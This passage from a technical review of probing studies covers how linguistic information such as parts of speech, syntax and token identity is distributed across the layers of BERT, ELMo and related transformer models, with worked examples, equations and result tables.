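Suppose "call" and "meet" are each used 20 times. "Call" is a noun in 18 uses and a verb in 2, and "meet" is a verb in 18 and a noun in 2 (as in "a track meet"). Each hidden state has two coordinates. At the input, the first is $-4$ for "call" and $4$ for "meet", and the second is always 0. By a later layer, context has subtracted 6 from the first coordinate in half of the uses and added 6 in the other half, regardless of tag. It has also set the second coordinate to $-1$ for nouns and $1$ for verbs.

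| | Input | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| "call" as a noun (18 uses) | (−4, 0) | (−10, −1) or (2, −1) |
| "call" as a verb (2 uses) | (−4, 0) | (−10, 1) or (2, 1) |
| "meet" as a verb (18 uses) | (4, 0) | (−2, 1) or (10, 1) |
| "meet" as a noun (2 uses) | (4, 0) | (−2, −1) or (10, −1) |
| Spread of a tag's points, relative to half the distance between the tag centres | 0.75 | 1.93 |
| Accuracy of the best linear rule | 90% | 100% |
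| Accuracy of a rule fitted to one noun use of "call" and one verb use of "meet" | 90% | 60% on average |

The tag clouds are more than twice as wide at the later layer as at the input, relative to the distance between them, and this tangling lowers capacity. But a horizontal line separates the tags perfectly at the later layer, while no rule can tag the four unusual uses correctly at the input. A probe trained on plenty of data finds that line, but one trained on two examples mostly picks up the large, irrelevant shifts in the first coordinate and would have done better on the input vectors.

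Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found the same reversal in ELMo. They added up the loss of a part-of-speech probe as it learned from more examples. After 461 examples, the input layer had the lowest total (885, against 1,009 and 1,018 for the two layers above it). After 474,838, it had the highest (92,403, against 52,649 and 65,469). So whether deeper layers make parts of speech easier to separate depends on how many labelled examples are available.

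Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) support the reconciliation more directly in *Conditional probing*. They trained one linear probe on a word's input vector alone and another on the input vector joined to the hidden state at a given layer. The second probe's advantage is the part-of-speech information that the layer adds to the word itself. In RoBERTa, a plain comparison of the layers showed part-of-speech information decaying in the later ones, but the part that the word alone could not supply lasted much deeper. In the example's terms, the first coordinate becomes noisy while the second survives.

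The example makes separation across words easier by assuming that context moves the verb uses of both words in the same direction. If context instead moved the verb uses of "call" up and those of "meet" down, with the noun uses going the opposite way, each word would still separate perfectly by tag. But even without the sideways shifts, the four groups would form the square whose diagonal corners share a tag, and no line could separate the nouns from the verbs. Separation within words therefore helps a probe across words only if the directions agree to some extent.

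Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far they agree, in six next-token models. They took 78 words that occur as both noun and verb and split the average hidden state of word $i$ in class $c$ into

$$
M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)
$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the shift shared by all uses of a word, $\beta$ is the shift shared by all nouns or all verbs, and $\gamma$ is what remains, such as a shift specific to "walk" as a verb. In the table above, $\gamma$ is zero. In the version with opposite directions, $\beta$ is zero and $\gamma$ contains all the information about tags.

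Real models are in between. The shared part $\beta$ accounted for 4 to 8 per cent of the variation among these averages. The word-specific part $\gamma$ accounted for 10 to 25 per cent at the deepest layer but almost none at the input. With the shared direction removed, linear probes fitted separately to each word still distinguished its noun uses from its verb uses 90 to 94 per cent of the time in the two largest models.

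Much of the separation is thus particular to each word. The word-specific directions rarely cancel in hundreds of dimensions as they do in a plane, so one boundary may still work for most words, but a probe needs training examples of many words to find it. This would also help explain the effect of training-set size. The evidence for BERT is indirect, but the rise in capacity across the 25 ambiguous words suggests that its word-specific directions are at least partly aligned.

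### Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags

If BERT's pretraining leaves parts of speech tangled at visible positions, fine-tuning it to tag parts of speech should separate them. The 2020 team did this and measured capacity at visible positions during fine-tuning.

| Training steps | Capacity | Capacity relative to the embedding layer | F1 on tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
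| 10 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.136 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.236 | 1.63 | 0.87 |

By the fiftieth step, separability rose across the layers instead of falling. The team reports a correlation of 0.93 between capacity and F1, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other, since there are only five measurements and both quantities grow with training. In the first ten steps, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.34 while capacity barely changed, presumably because the new output classifier was learning to use features that were already there.

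Fine-tuning had little effect on part-of-speech capacity at masked positions, which surprised the team. The tagging data contain no [MASK] symbols, so the new task does not directly train the hidden states at those positions. But masked and visible positions share all their weights, so one might have expected some effect at masked positions too.

The effect on other label sets also differed between positions. At visible positions, capacity rose for words, named entities, semantic tags and tree depth, which the team interprets as transfer between tasks. At masked positions, most label sets gained slightly, but words and named entities became more tangled. The gain for visible words makes sense because the 80 words include many function words with different tags, so a network that separates determiners from prepositions also separates "the" from "of".

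Fine-tuning BERT on part-of-speech tagging can make labels that don't match the tags harder to separate. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tested 40 labels for the function of a preposition, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time. Part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, and fine-tuning on it shrank the gap between each of the 40 labels and its nearest neighbour. A small network trained on the frozen hidden states then identified the function with 83.2 per cent accuracy, down from 87.8 per cent before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning instead on a closely related task, identifying the role that the preposition's phrase plays in the sentence, widened 27 of the gaps, narrowed 13 and raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent.

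## What linear probes find in each layer of BERT

Researchers have fitted probes to BERT's layers for many properties besides part of speech. In 2019, two teams reported that simple grammar becomes readable in the lower layers, while links between distant words and some aspects of meaning become readable higher up. Others have since questioned this order and what a probe's accuracy measures.

### The order of tasks by depth

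Older language-processing software worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to people. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used eight labelling tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order. The table shows six of them on an invented sentence, "Tom gave the nurse his coat".

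| Task | Words the classifier receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | gave | verb |
| Constituents | his coat | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | coat, gave | direct object |
| Entities | Tom | person |
| Semantic roles | gave, the nurse | receiver |
| Coreference | Tom, his | same person |

The other two tasks concern relations, such as the one between a tool and its user, and properties of participants, such as whether they acted on purpose.

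The method is called edge probing. The classifier receives only the hidden states of the marked words, so information about the rest of the sentence can reach it only through BERT, whose weights stay frozen. The classifier is a small two-layer network, so its scores are not direct evidence of linear separability.

The team measured depth in two ways. In one, the classifier reads all layers at once, as a weighted sum of each token's hidden states:

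$$
h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}
$$

Layer 0 is the input vector. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to one. The classifier learns them for each task along with its own weights. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under the weights $s_\ell$, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$.

The other measure uses a series of classifiers. Classifier $\ell$ may mix only layers 0 to $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is its improvement over classifier $\ell-1$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

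$$
\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}
$$

In an invented example, a classifier scores 80 from a four-layer network's input vectors alone, and 90, 94, 96 and 96 as it gains access to each further layer. The expected layer depends only on the improvements of 10, 4, 2 and 0, not on the initial 80, so it is $(10 + 8 + 6)/16 = 1.5$.

In the 24-layer BERT, both measures put parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer model gave the same general order. But the two measures put many tasks at different depths, with the largest improvements in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many labels. For instance, 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags were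 already correct at layer 0.

The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. One test sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" is a sports team. By layer 2 or 3 in Tenney and colleagues' layer-by-layer trace, the semantic role probe had settled on "toronto" as the thing being smoked. The entity probe changed its label from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7, although a traditional pipeline identifies named entities before roles.

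### Whole sentences and masked verbs

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion from ten tasks about whole sentences. They trained classifiers on the hidden state of the special token that starts the input, using each layer of the 12-layer model, and ran the same test on an untrained copy. They concluded that the classifiers do best on surface tasks in the lower layers, syntactic tasks in the middle layers and semantic tasks in the upper layers.

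| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Lead over untrained copy at best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 3.9 | 69.5 |
| Which word is present | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 69.6 | 49.1 |
| Depth of syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 13.0 | 34.7 |
| Main constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 39.5 | 76.5 |
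| Word order disturbed | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 37.1 | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 28.0 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 21.9 | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 21.1 | 78.7 |
| Noun or verb replaced | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 15.3 | 65.2 |
| Clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 28.9 | 74.9 |

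Accuracy on the surface tasks peaks in early layers, but the peaks for the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap. Accuracy on subject number, a semantic task, peaks at layer 6, three layers before that for disturbed word order, a syntactic task. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, so its best layer leads the others in that range by at most half a point.

The start token, like [MASK], is the same input symbol in every sentence, so the rise in the lower layers partly results from the choice of token.

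The results were different for phrases made of visible words. Jawahar's team built vectors for about 3,500 stretches of text, such as "to demonstrate", and grouped them into ten clusters without using labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the match between the clusters and the true phrase types fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. This agrees with the loss of separability at visible words.

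The same team then took sentences from an existing test of grammatical agreement, masked the verb, and trained a classifier on that position to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. With no other noun between subject and verb, the score rose from 90.9 at layer 1 to 95.7 at layer 8. With one intervening noun of the opposite number, as in "the keys to the cabinet", it rose from 40.4 to 75.7. With four, it rose from 20.0 to 48.9 at layer 9, which is about chance. None of the model's 12 layers fully solved the cases with intervening nouns. The scores far below 50 suggest that the classifier relied on the nearest noun in the lower layers.

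### How far the order depends on the measure

Each of Tenney's two measures can put tasks in an order that has little to do with how the network works. The expected layer depends on the mix of easy and hard examples in a dataset. Suppose that in two tasks every easy example becomes solvable at layer 1 and every hard one at layer 8. If 90 per cent of the examples are easy in one task and 50 per cent in the other, the expected layers are 1.7 and 4.5, although the network treats each kind of example identically in both. The classifiers can also use all lower layers, so the expected layer reflects where information first becomes available and mostly doesn't show whether it is lost later.

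The centre of gravity has other weaknesses. Equal weights on all 25 vectors of the large model give a value of 12, so a task whose information is available in every layer appears to belong to the middle layers. Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights for relations and participants' properties. The weights also depend on the length of the vectors they multiply. If one layer's hidden states are twice as long as another's, they need only half the weight to make the same contribution.

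Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both teams' experiments in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found no conclusive support for a clean division by layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the information for a single task was spread over many layers. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that the depth of linguistic knowledge differs even among models closely related to BERT. Linguists also label the same sentence in different ways, and *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that the choice of linguistic theory affects probing results.

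Aoyama and Schneider (2022) provide good evidence against the suspicion that the trained classifiers create the order. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, they examined BERT's predictions for masked words layer by layer, without probes, and found the same broad division that the probing studies had reported. They also found that syntactic and semantic information sits at different layers for words of different syntactic categories, so assigning each task a single depth is too coarse. Their evidence comes from masked positions, whereas Tenney's classifiers took visible words as input.

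*Derivational Probing* (2025) replaced the broad tasks with the links of a single syntax tree. It used a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance

$$
d(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert
$$

approximates the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Connecting the words by the shortest total distance then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of correct links. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the links from "received" to "film" and "reviews" belong to the clause, while the link from "reviews" to "positive" lies inside a phrase.

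The experiment scored the two kinds of link separately at each layer, using 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence types, the clause links had a higher expected layer than the links inside phrases. This supports a bottom-up order within syntax, but the result is subject to the weaknesses of the expected layer as a measure. Links inside phrases also often join neighbouring words, which makes them easier to guess.

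The same work linked BERT's errors in verb agreement to the layer at which the clause links form. But the 12-layer model failed to choose the grammatical sentence in only 16 of 1,000 cases.

### Which layers transfer best

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer of six models for seventeen tasks. In ELMo, a recurrent network, the first layer above the input was consistently the best. In the transformers, including BERT and OpenAI GPT, the best layer varied from task to task and was usually near the middle. A learned mixture of all the layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

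"Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations" fitted a new output step to each layer of three versions of ELMo and measured how well it predicted neighbouring words. The layers that predicted words best tended to do worst on the probing tasks. The paper explains this as a trade-off in which the layers nearest the output give up general information to serve the training objective, because a hidden state has a fixed size.

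Linear probes did well on most tasks and poorly on a few. On finding the words that need correction in learners' English, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 47.5. On predicting the label of the phrase three levels above a word in the syntax tree, the two kinds of probe scored 67.5 and 78.8, and a recurrent network trained on top of the hidden states scored 85.0. The scores alone do not show whether the stronger classifiers used information that a linear probe cannot extract or learned to do the task themselves.

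### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for whether a probe is memorising tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so that every "dog" might count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. No language model can have learned the random tags in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

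The random task still has some structure because each word always gets the same tag. A probe can reach high accuracy if it can identify the word from the hidden state and that word appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, with 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
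| One hidden layer of 10 units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The larger probe has about 1.07 million weights, and the linear one has 46,000. The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones. Its high score on real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since it could have memorised most of the word-to-tag pairs. Shrinking the hidden layer made the larger probes reliably selective, but dropout, a common regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training, did not.

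The two linear rows show a problem with comparing layers. The first layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher, but the second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher. The second layer is more selective only because its accuracy on the random tags is 6.0 points lower. A layer in which words are harder to identify will score higher on selectivity even if it contains no more information about grammar. At BERT's visible positions, words become harder to identify with depth, so selectivity should tend to be higher in deeper layers for this reason alone.

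*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a different objection, questioning the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should do equally well whatever hidden states it receives. But random tags depend on word identity, so hidden states that preserve word identity make them easier to learn. The paper's own probe, which works through a trained prompt, reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By the logic of control tasks, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

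### Measuring effort by description length

Selectivity depends on the choice of probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that takes account of the effort needed to extract the tags. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the correct tags, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct tag, sending the tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A tag with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015.

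Bob also needs the probe, and sending a complicated one would cost many bits. The online version of the method avoids sending it by teaching Bob as the transmission goes on. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags without any model. Both then train the same probe on those tags and use it to code the next portion, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in growing portions until the end. With $K$ possible tags and portions $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

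$$
L = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{n \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_n \mid x_n)}
$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of tags in the first portion, $y_n$ is the correct tag for hidden state $x_n$, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all portions before $B_j$. A short code means that the probe predicted well and that a few examples were enough to teach it. The measure therefore builds in the effect of training-set size, which reversed the trend across layers in the earlier tagging experiments.

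Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data, the ELMo model and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. At layer 1, encoding the real tags took about 0.1 bits each, compared with 5.5 bits without a model. The layer with the higher tagging accuracy changed with the random seed (97.5% for layer 1 and 97.3% for layer 2 with one seed, 97.4% and 97.5% with another), but the code was shorter for layer 1 with every seed.

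Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the input had random weights, on the edge-probing tasks. For parts of speech, accuracy was 91.3% from the input vectors, 95.7% with random layers and 97.8% with trained ones. The code lengths were 462, 294 and 192 thousand bits, so context saved 270 thousand bits, and random mixing of neighbouring words accounted for 168 thousand of them. Voita and Titov compare compression ratios instead (24.5, 38.5 and 58.8), on which the random layers account for 14 of the 34 points gained. On either scale, a good share of what a probe gains from context does not depend on training those layers.

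Researchers still use selectivity and description-length probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description-length probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies control tasks to part-of-speech tagging in languages the early studies left out.

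### Rare constructions

Parts of speech are easy to probe for because the word alone usually gives the tag. Recent work has chosen patterns that the word alone does not reveal. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (Scivetti and Schneider, 2025) studies English phrases that repeat a noun around a preposition, such as "day to day" and "face to face", and compares them with sentences that contain the same sequence by accident, such as "sticking plastic to plastic". The paper trains a linear probe to distinguish the two from the hidden state of "to".

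No noun appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy passed 90 per cent by layer 5 of the 12-layer BERT, compared with about 68 per cent for a probe on context-free vectors of the nouns. Ten training examples per class were enough for a strong result. The researchers then scrambled the test sentences, for example into "go to room room". In layers 1 to 3 the probe often classified the scrambled phrases as real. It rejected them best at layer 9, so a probe can detect the construction's vocabulary several layers before it can reliably detect its form.

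A control probe, trained on random labels for each noun, scored near chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because the random labels of the training nouns cannot help the probe predict those of test nouns it has never seen. The data split already prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising nouns. The test set also contained only 72 lookalikes against about 1,400 real examples.

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, argued that the English lookalikes were too easy to tell from the construction because their syntax differs. Their Italian study included closely related constructions among its 989 lookalikes and tested four BERT-type models. The probes still did well, but they beat a probe trained on context-free vectors only in the middle and late layers. They also worked when the researchers replaced the preposition with the symbol for an unknown word.

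In the English study, every "to" enters BERT with the same word vector, so the context that makes the vectors for "to" spread out in deeper layers also provides the information about which construction each "to" belongs to.

### Newer models

Li and Subramani found that inflection stays readable at every depth in 25 models, while base forms become less readable with depth. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for base forms. They take the low value to mean that high accuracy on base forms comes mostly from surface correlations. However, the test could hardly have produced any other result, because a word's written form nearly always determines its base form, just as it determines the random label, so both tasks largely test memory for words. The result for inflection is more informative because a few categories cover thousands of words.

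The probes with a hidden layer were less selective than the linear ones for both properties, as in Hewitt and Liang's work. The drop in the linear probes' accuracy on base forms also varied by language. Averaged over models, accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, where words take many suffixes, but stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese.

The team also changed hidden states directly. They took the average difference between, say, words ending in "-ing" and words ending in "-ed", added it to the hidden state of "jumped", and checked whether their linear classifier now labelled the word as an "-ing" form. It usually did. Because the test relied on their own classifier, it shows that inflection lies along a consistent direction, but not whether BERT uses that direction when it predicts words.

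### What probes can say about masking

Most probing studies do not compare two networks that differ only in their training objective, so they cannot show that masking caused their results. Li and Subramani found that inflection could be read throughout the layers of both masked and next-token models, so that property does not require masking. Accuracy in reading base forms fell fastest across the layers of the masked models, but those models also differ from the others in size, age and training text.

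In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the best layers of the 12-layer BERT averaged 84.1 over ten tasks, and those of the 12-layer OpenAI GPT averaged 75.0. They attribute the difference to GPT's left-to-right attention, and note that its lowercased training text hurt its performance on names. BERT also trained on about four times as much text (3.3 billion tokens against 800 million) and on next-sentence prediction. They left a systematic comparison to future work.

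"Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations" compares training objectives in a controlled experiment, using ELMo's network instead of BERT, which reportedly had no publicly available pretraining code. Copies of the network were trained on the same small corpus with twelve objectives, eleven of them supervised and the other predicting the next and previous words. With a learned mixture of layers, word prediction averaged 66.5 on the probing tasks, the best supervised objective 66.1, and an untrained network 54.4. The same network trained to predict words on a far larger corpus reached 78.9, a gain of over 12 points, compared with less than half a point from switching from the best supervised objective to word prediction. A nine-point difference between two models trained on different texts therefore cannot be attributed to masking.

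## One network trained on three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained three copies of the same network from the same starting weights and on the same English sentences. One copy learned to predict the next token, one learned masked language modelling, and one learned to translate. Most probing studies lack this kind of comparison.

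The network was smaller than BERT, with six layers and 512 numbers per hidden state, and had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The main runs used 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, but the two language models were trained only on the English sentences. The team repeated the experiments with English and French, with training sets of 2.5 to 38 million pairs and with several random initialisations, and the findings held throughout. The masked model used BERT's 15 per cent masking recipe without next-sentence prediction.

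| Objective | Words a token can draw on | Use of the top hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | itself and earlier words | predicts the following token |
| Masked language modelling | the whole sentence | predicts the token at the same position |
| Translation | the whole sentence | feeds a second network, which writes the translation |

The three copies still differ in more than the loss. The next-token model sees no right-hand context, which confounds its comparison with the masked model, as it did the comparison between GPT and BERT. The masked model also trained for a fixed one million steps, while the other two trained until they converged.

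### Compression and prediction

Voita and colleagues interpret their results through the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. A good representation $T$ of an input $X$, for predicting an output $Y$, keeps what helps with $Y$ and drops the rest. Formally, it maximises

$$
I(T;Y) - \beta\, I(T;X)
$$

where the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, and $\beta$ sets the price of keeping detail about the input.

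In "The train to Leeds was", the next word could be "late" or "full", but either could follow "is" equally well. Distinguishing "was" from "is" at that position therefore does little to lower a next-token model's loss. A masked model predicts the verb itself at that position, so its loss depends directly on the distinction.

However, a token's hidden state also supplies information to other tokens, so a layer may have to keep details that the prediction at that position doesn't need. Training also may not reach the optimum that the bottleneck describes. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, a real network can keep irrelevant detail and discard relevant detail.

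### How much a hidden state reveals about its token

The first measure estimates the mutual information between a token and its hidden state. For each model and layer, the team collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of nearby points. They then replaced each hidden state by its cluster number $c$ and counted how often each token $w$ fell into each cluster:

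$$
I(C;W) = \sum_{c,w} p(c,w)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,w)}{p(c)\,p(w)}
$$

Suppose the tokens are "is", "are", "was" and "were", all equally common. If every cluster contains only one of the words, the cluster number identifies the word and the mutual information is 2 bits. The mutual information falls to 1 bit if the clusters mix "is" with "was" and "are" with "were", and to zero if they mix all four evenly.

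Voita and colleagues gave all three models unmasked sentences. Information about the current token fell from layer to layer in the next-token model, and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model it fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. The team calls these two stages context encoding and token reconstruction.

In the masked language model, at positions where masking had replaced the original token with a random one, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the correct token rose. In the next-token model, information about the current token likewise fell while information about the next token rose, though the two processes were less distinct.

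The masking recipe suggests why a masked model should reconstruct a token that it can already see. Among the ordinary-looking tokens that count towards the loss, half are originals and half are random substitutes. Suppose the program draws substitutes evenly from 32,000 tokens, and the context alone gives the visible token a probability $p$. The odds that the visible token is the right answer are then

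$$
\frac{p}{(1-p)/32{,}000} \approx 32{,}000\,p
$$

for small $p$. If the context gives the token a probability of one in a thousand, the odds are still 32 to 1 in its favour. The best policy is to repeat the visible token unless the context makes it rarer than about one in 32,000. That takes both an estimate from context and the identity of the token, which fits the two stages, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

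*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), a later analysis, gives some support for early context encoding in BERT. It measured the mixing ratio, roughly the share of a token's updated vector that comes from other tokens, and found it higher in the earlier layers than in the later ones. In the middle and deep layers, the ratio was 15 to 20 per cent overall but 19 to 30 per cent for [MASK], which hides the original token from the network.

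### What "losing" a token means

The estimate does not show that information has left the hidden state. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) studied the same kind of estimate in simpler networks, using bins where Voita's team used clusters. A network that adds no random noise turns each input into one fixed hidden state, so with a finite set of inputs, the true mutual information between input and layer stays constant for almost any weights. The binned estimate instead rises and falls with how tightly the hidden states cluster.

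Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a related result for next-token transformers. With probability one, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, both at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. In principle, then, the hidden state at each position identifies all the text up to and including the current token. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not strictly cover the 2019 network, which followed an older design with a kinked activation function. It still makes it implausible that the 2019 network literally loses the token.

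So a next-token model "loses" a token in the sense that the token's identity no longer determines which hidden states lie close together. A whole layer cannot regain information that an earlier layer has dropped, and Voita and colleagues infer that in the reconstruction stage a single token's state must regain the token's identity from other tokens in the sentence. But the state could also have kept the identity as a small difference that the top layers then enlarged.

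Something similar happens in a next-token model with a billion weights, which Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) examined in *TIDE*. They used template sentences that differ in a single token, such as 1847 in place of 1851, or "ibuprofen" in place of "acetaminophen". The hidden states of the two tokens stayed very close through most layers and moved apart only in the last few. Some difference between the states must have survived the middle layers, because nothing else could have pushed them apart later in a left-to-right model with identical preceding words. This is evidence against the paper's description of distinctions erased by the middle layers as permanently lost.

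### Distances between layers and between models

The second measure compares two sets of hidden states for the same tokens, taken from two layers or from two networks. It is a form of canonical correlation analysis. The method finds a weighted sum of the numbers in the first set and a weighted sum of those in the second that correlate as strongly as possible across tokens, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If pair $i$ has correlation $\rho_i$ and a weight $\alpha_i$ for its importance in the layer, with the weights adding up to one, the distance is

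$$
d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i
$$

A layer that only rotated or rescaled its input would be at distance zero from the layer below, because a linear map can undo both changes.

Across all tokens in 5,000 sentences, networks trained on different objectives were much farther apart than networks trained on the same objective from different initialisations. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than either was to the next-token model. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons, which their design cannot separate: both models see the whole sentence, and both focus on the current token, either to reconstruct it or to translate it.

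The distance between neighbouring layers shrank steadily with depth in the translation model but not in the two language models. The team connects the language models' pattern with their switch from encoding to prediction.

### Rare words and word dropout

The team used the same distance to measure how much each token changes and how much it influences other tokens. To measure change, they computed the distance between neighbouring layers for tokens of a given frequency. To measure influence, they stopped all other tokens from attending to one chosen token at one layer and measured how far the others' hidden states moved.

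Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones in the translation and next-token models, though in the next-token model the gap closed towards the top layers. Rare tokens generally had more influence on the rest of the sentence. In *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), a plain-language account of the work, Voita explains that tokens with a lot of information keep it and pass it on, while tokens with little absorb information from the others. Prepositions and conjunctions, like other frequent words, changed a lot and had little influence, which agrees with Ethayarajh's results for function words.

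The masked model differed in both respects. In its upper layers, rare tokens changed more than frequent ones, apparently because rare tokens are harder to reconstruct. Rare tokens were not the most influential in its lower layers, although they had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-token model.

The team suspected that corrupted input was responsible for the second difference. A network that often receives [MASK] or a random token in place of the original learns not to rely heavily on any one token before its context is clear. To test this, they retrained the translation and next-token models with word dropout, replacing each input token with a random one 10 per cent of the time, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

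This is the only experiment in the study that separates the parts of the masked objective. Noise in the input makes the influence of rare words milder. Such noise can accompany any objective, so a next-token model can show the same effect without filling in blanks. Voita and colleagues had earlier found a first-layer attention head in translation models that tended to point to the rarest tokens in each sentence, and they now regard it as probably a product of overfitting.

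### What the nearest hidden states have in common

For the third measure, the team randomly chose 100 of the 5,000 most frequent words and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For each occurrence, they found the other hidden states closest to it in the same layer and counted how many shared a given property with it.

To test for word identity, they mixed the 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words most similar to it, so that random neighbours would match about 10 per cent of the time. The curves closely resembled those from the clusters, including the recovery at the top of the masked model. In two-dimensional plots, "is", "are", "was" and "were" became more mixed in higher layers of the next-token model, and to a lesser extent in the translation model. In the masked model, the hidden states at masked positions formed a separate group in the first layer and separated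 by word in higher layers.

In the masked model, agreement on the adjacent words rose until the second layer and then fell. In the next-token model, agreement on the previous word declined while agreement on the following word grew. The translation model best preserved information about a token's position in the sentence, which the other two gradually lost.

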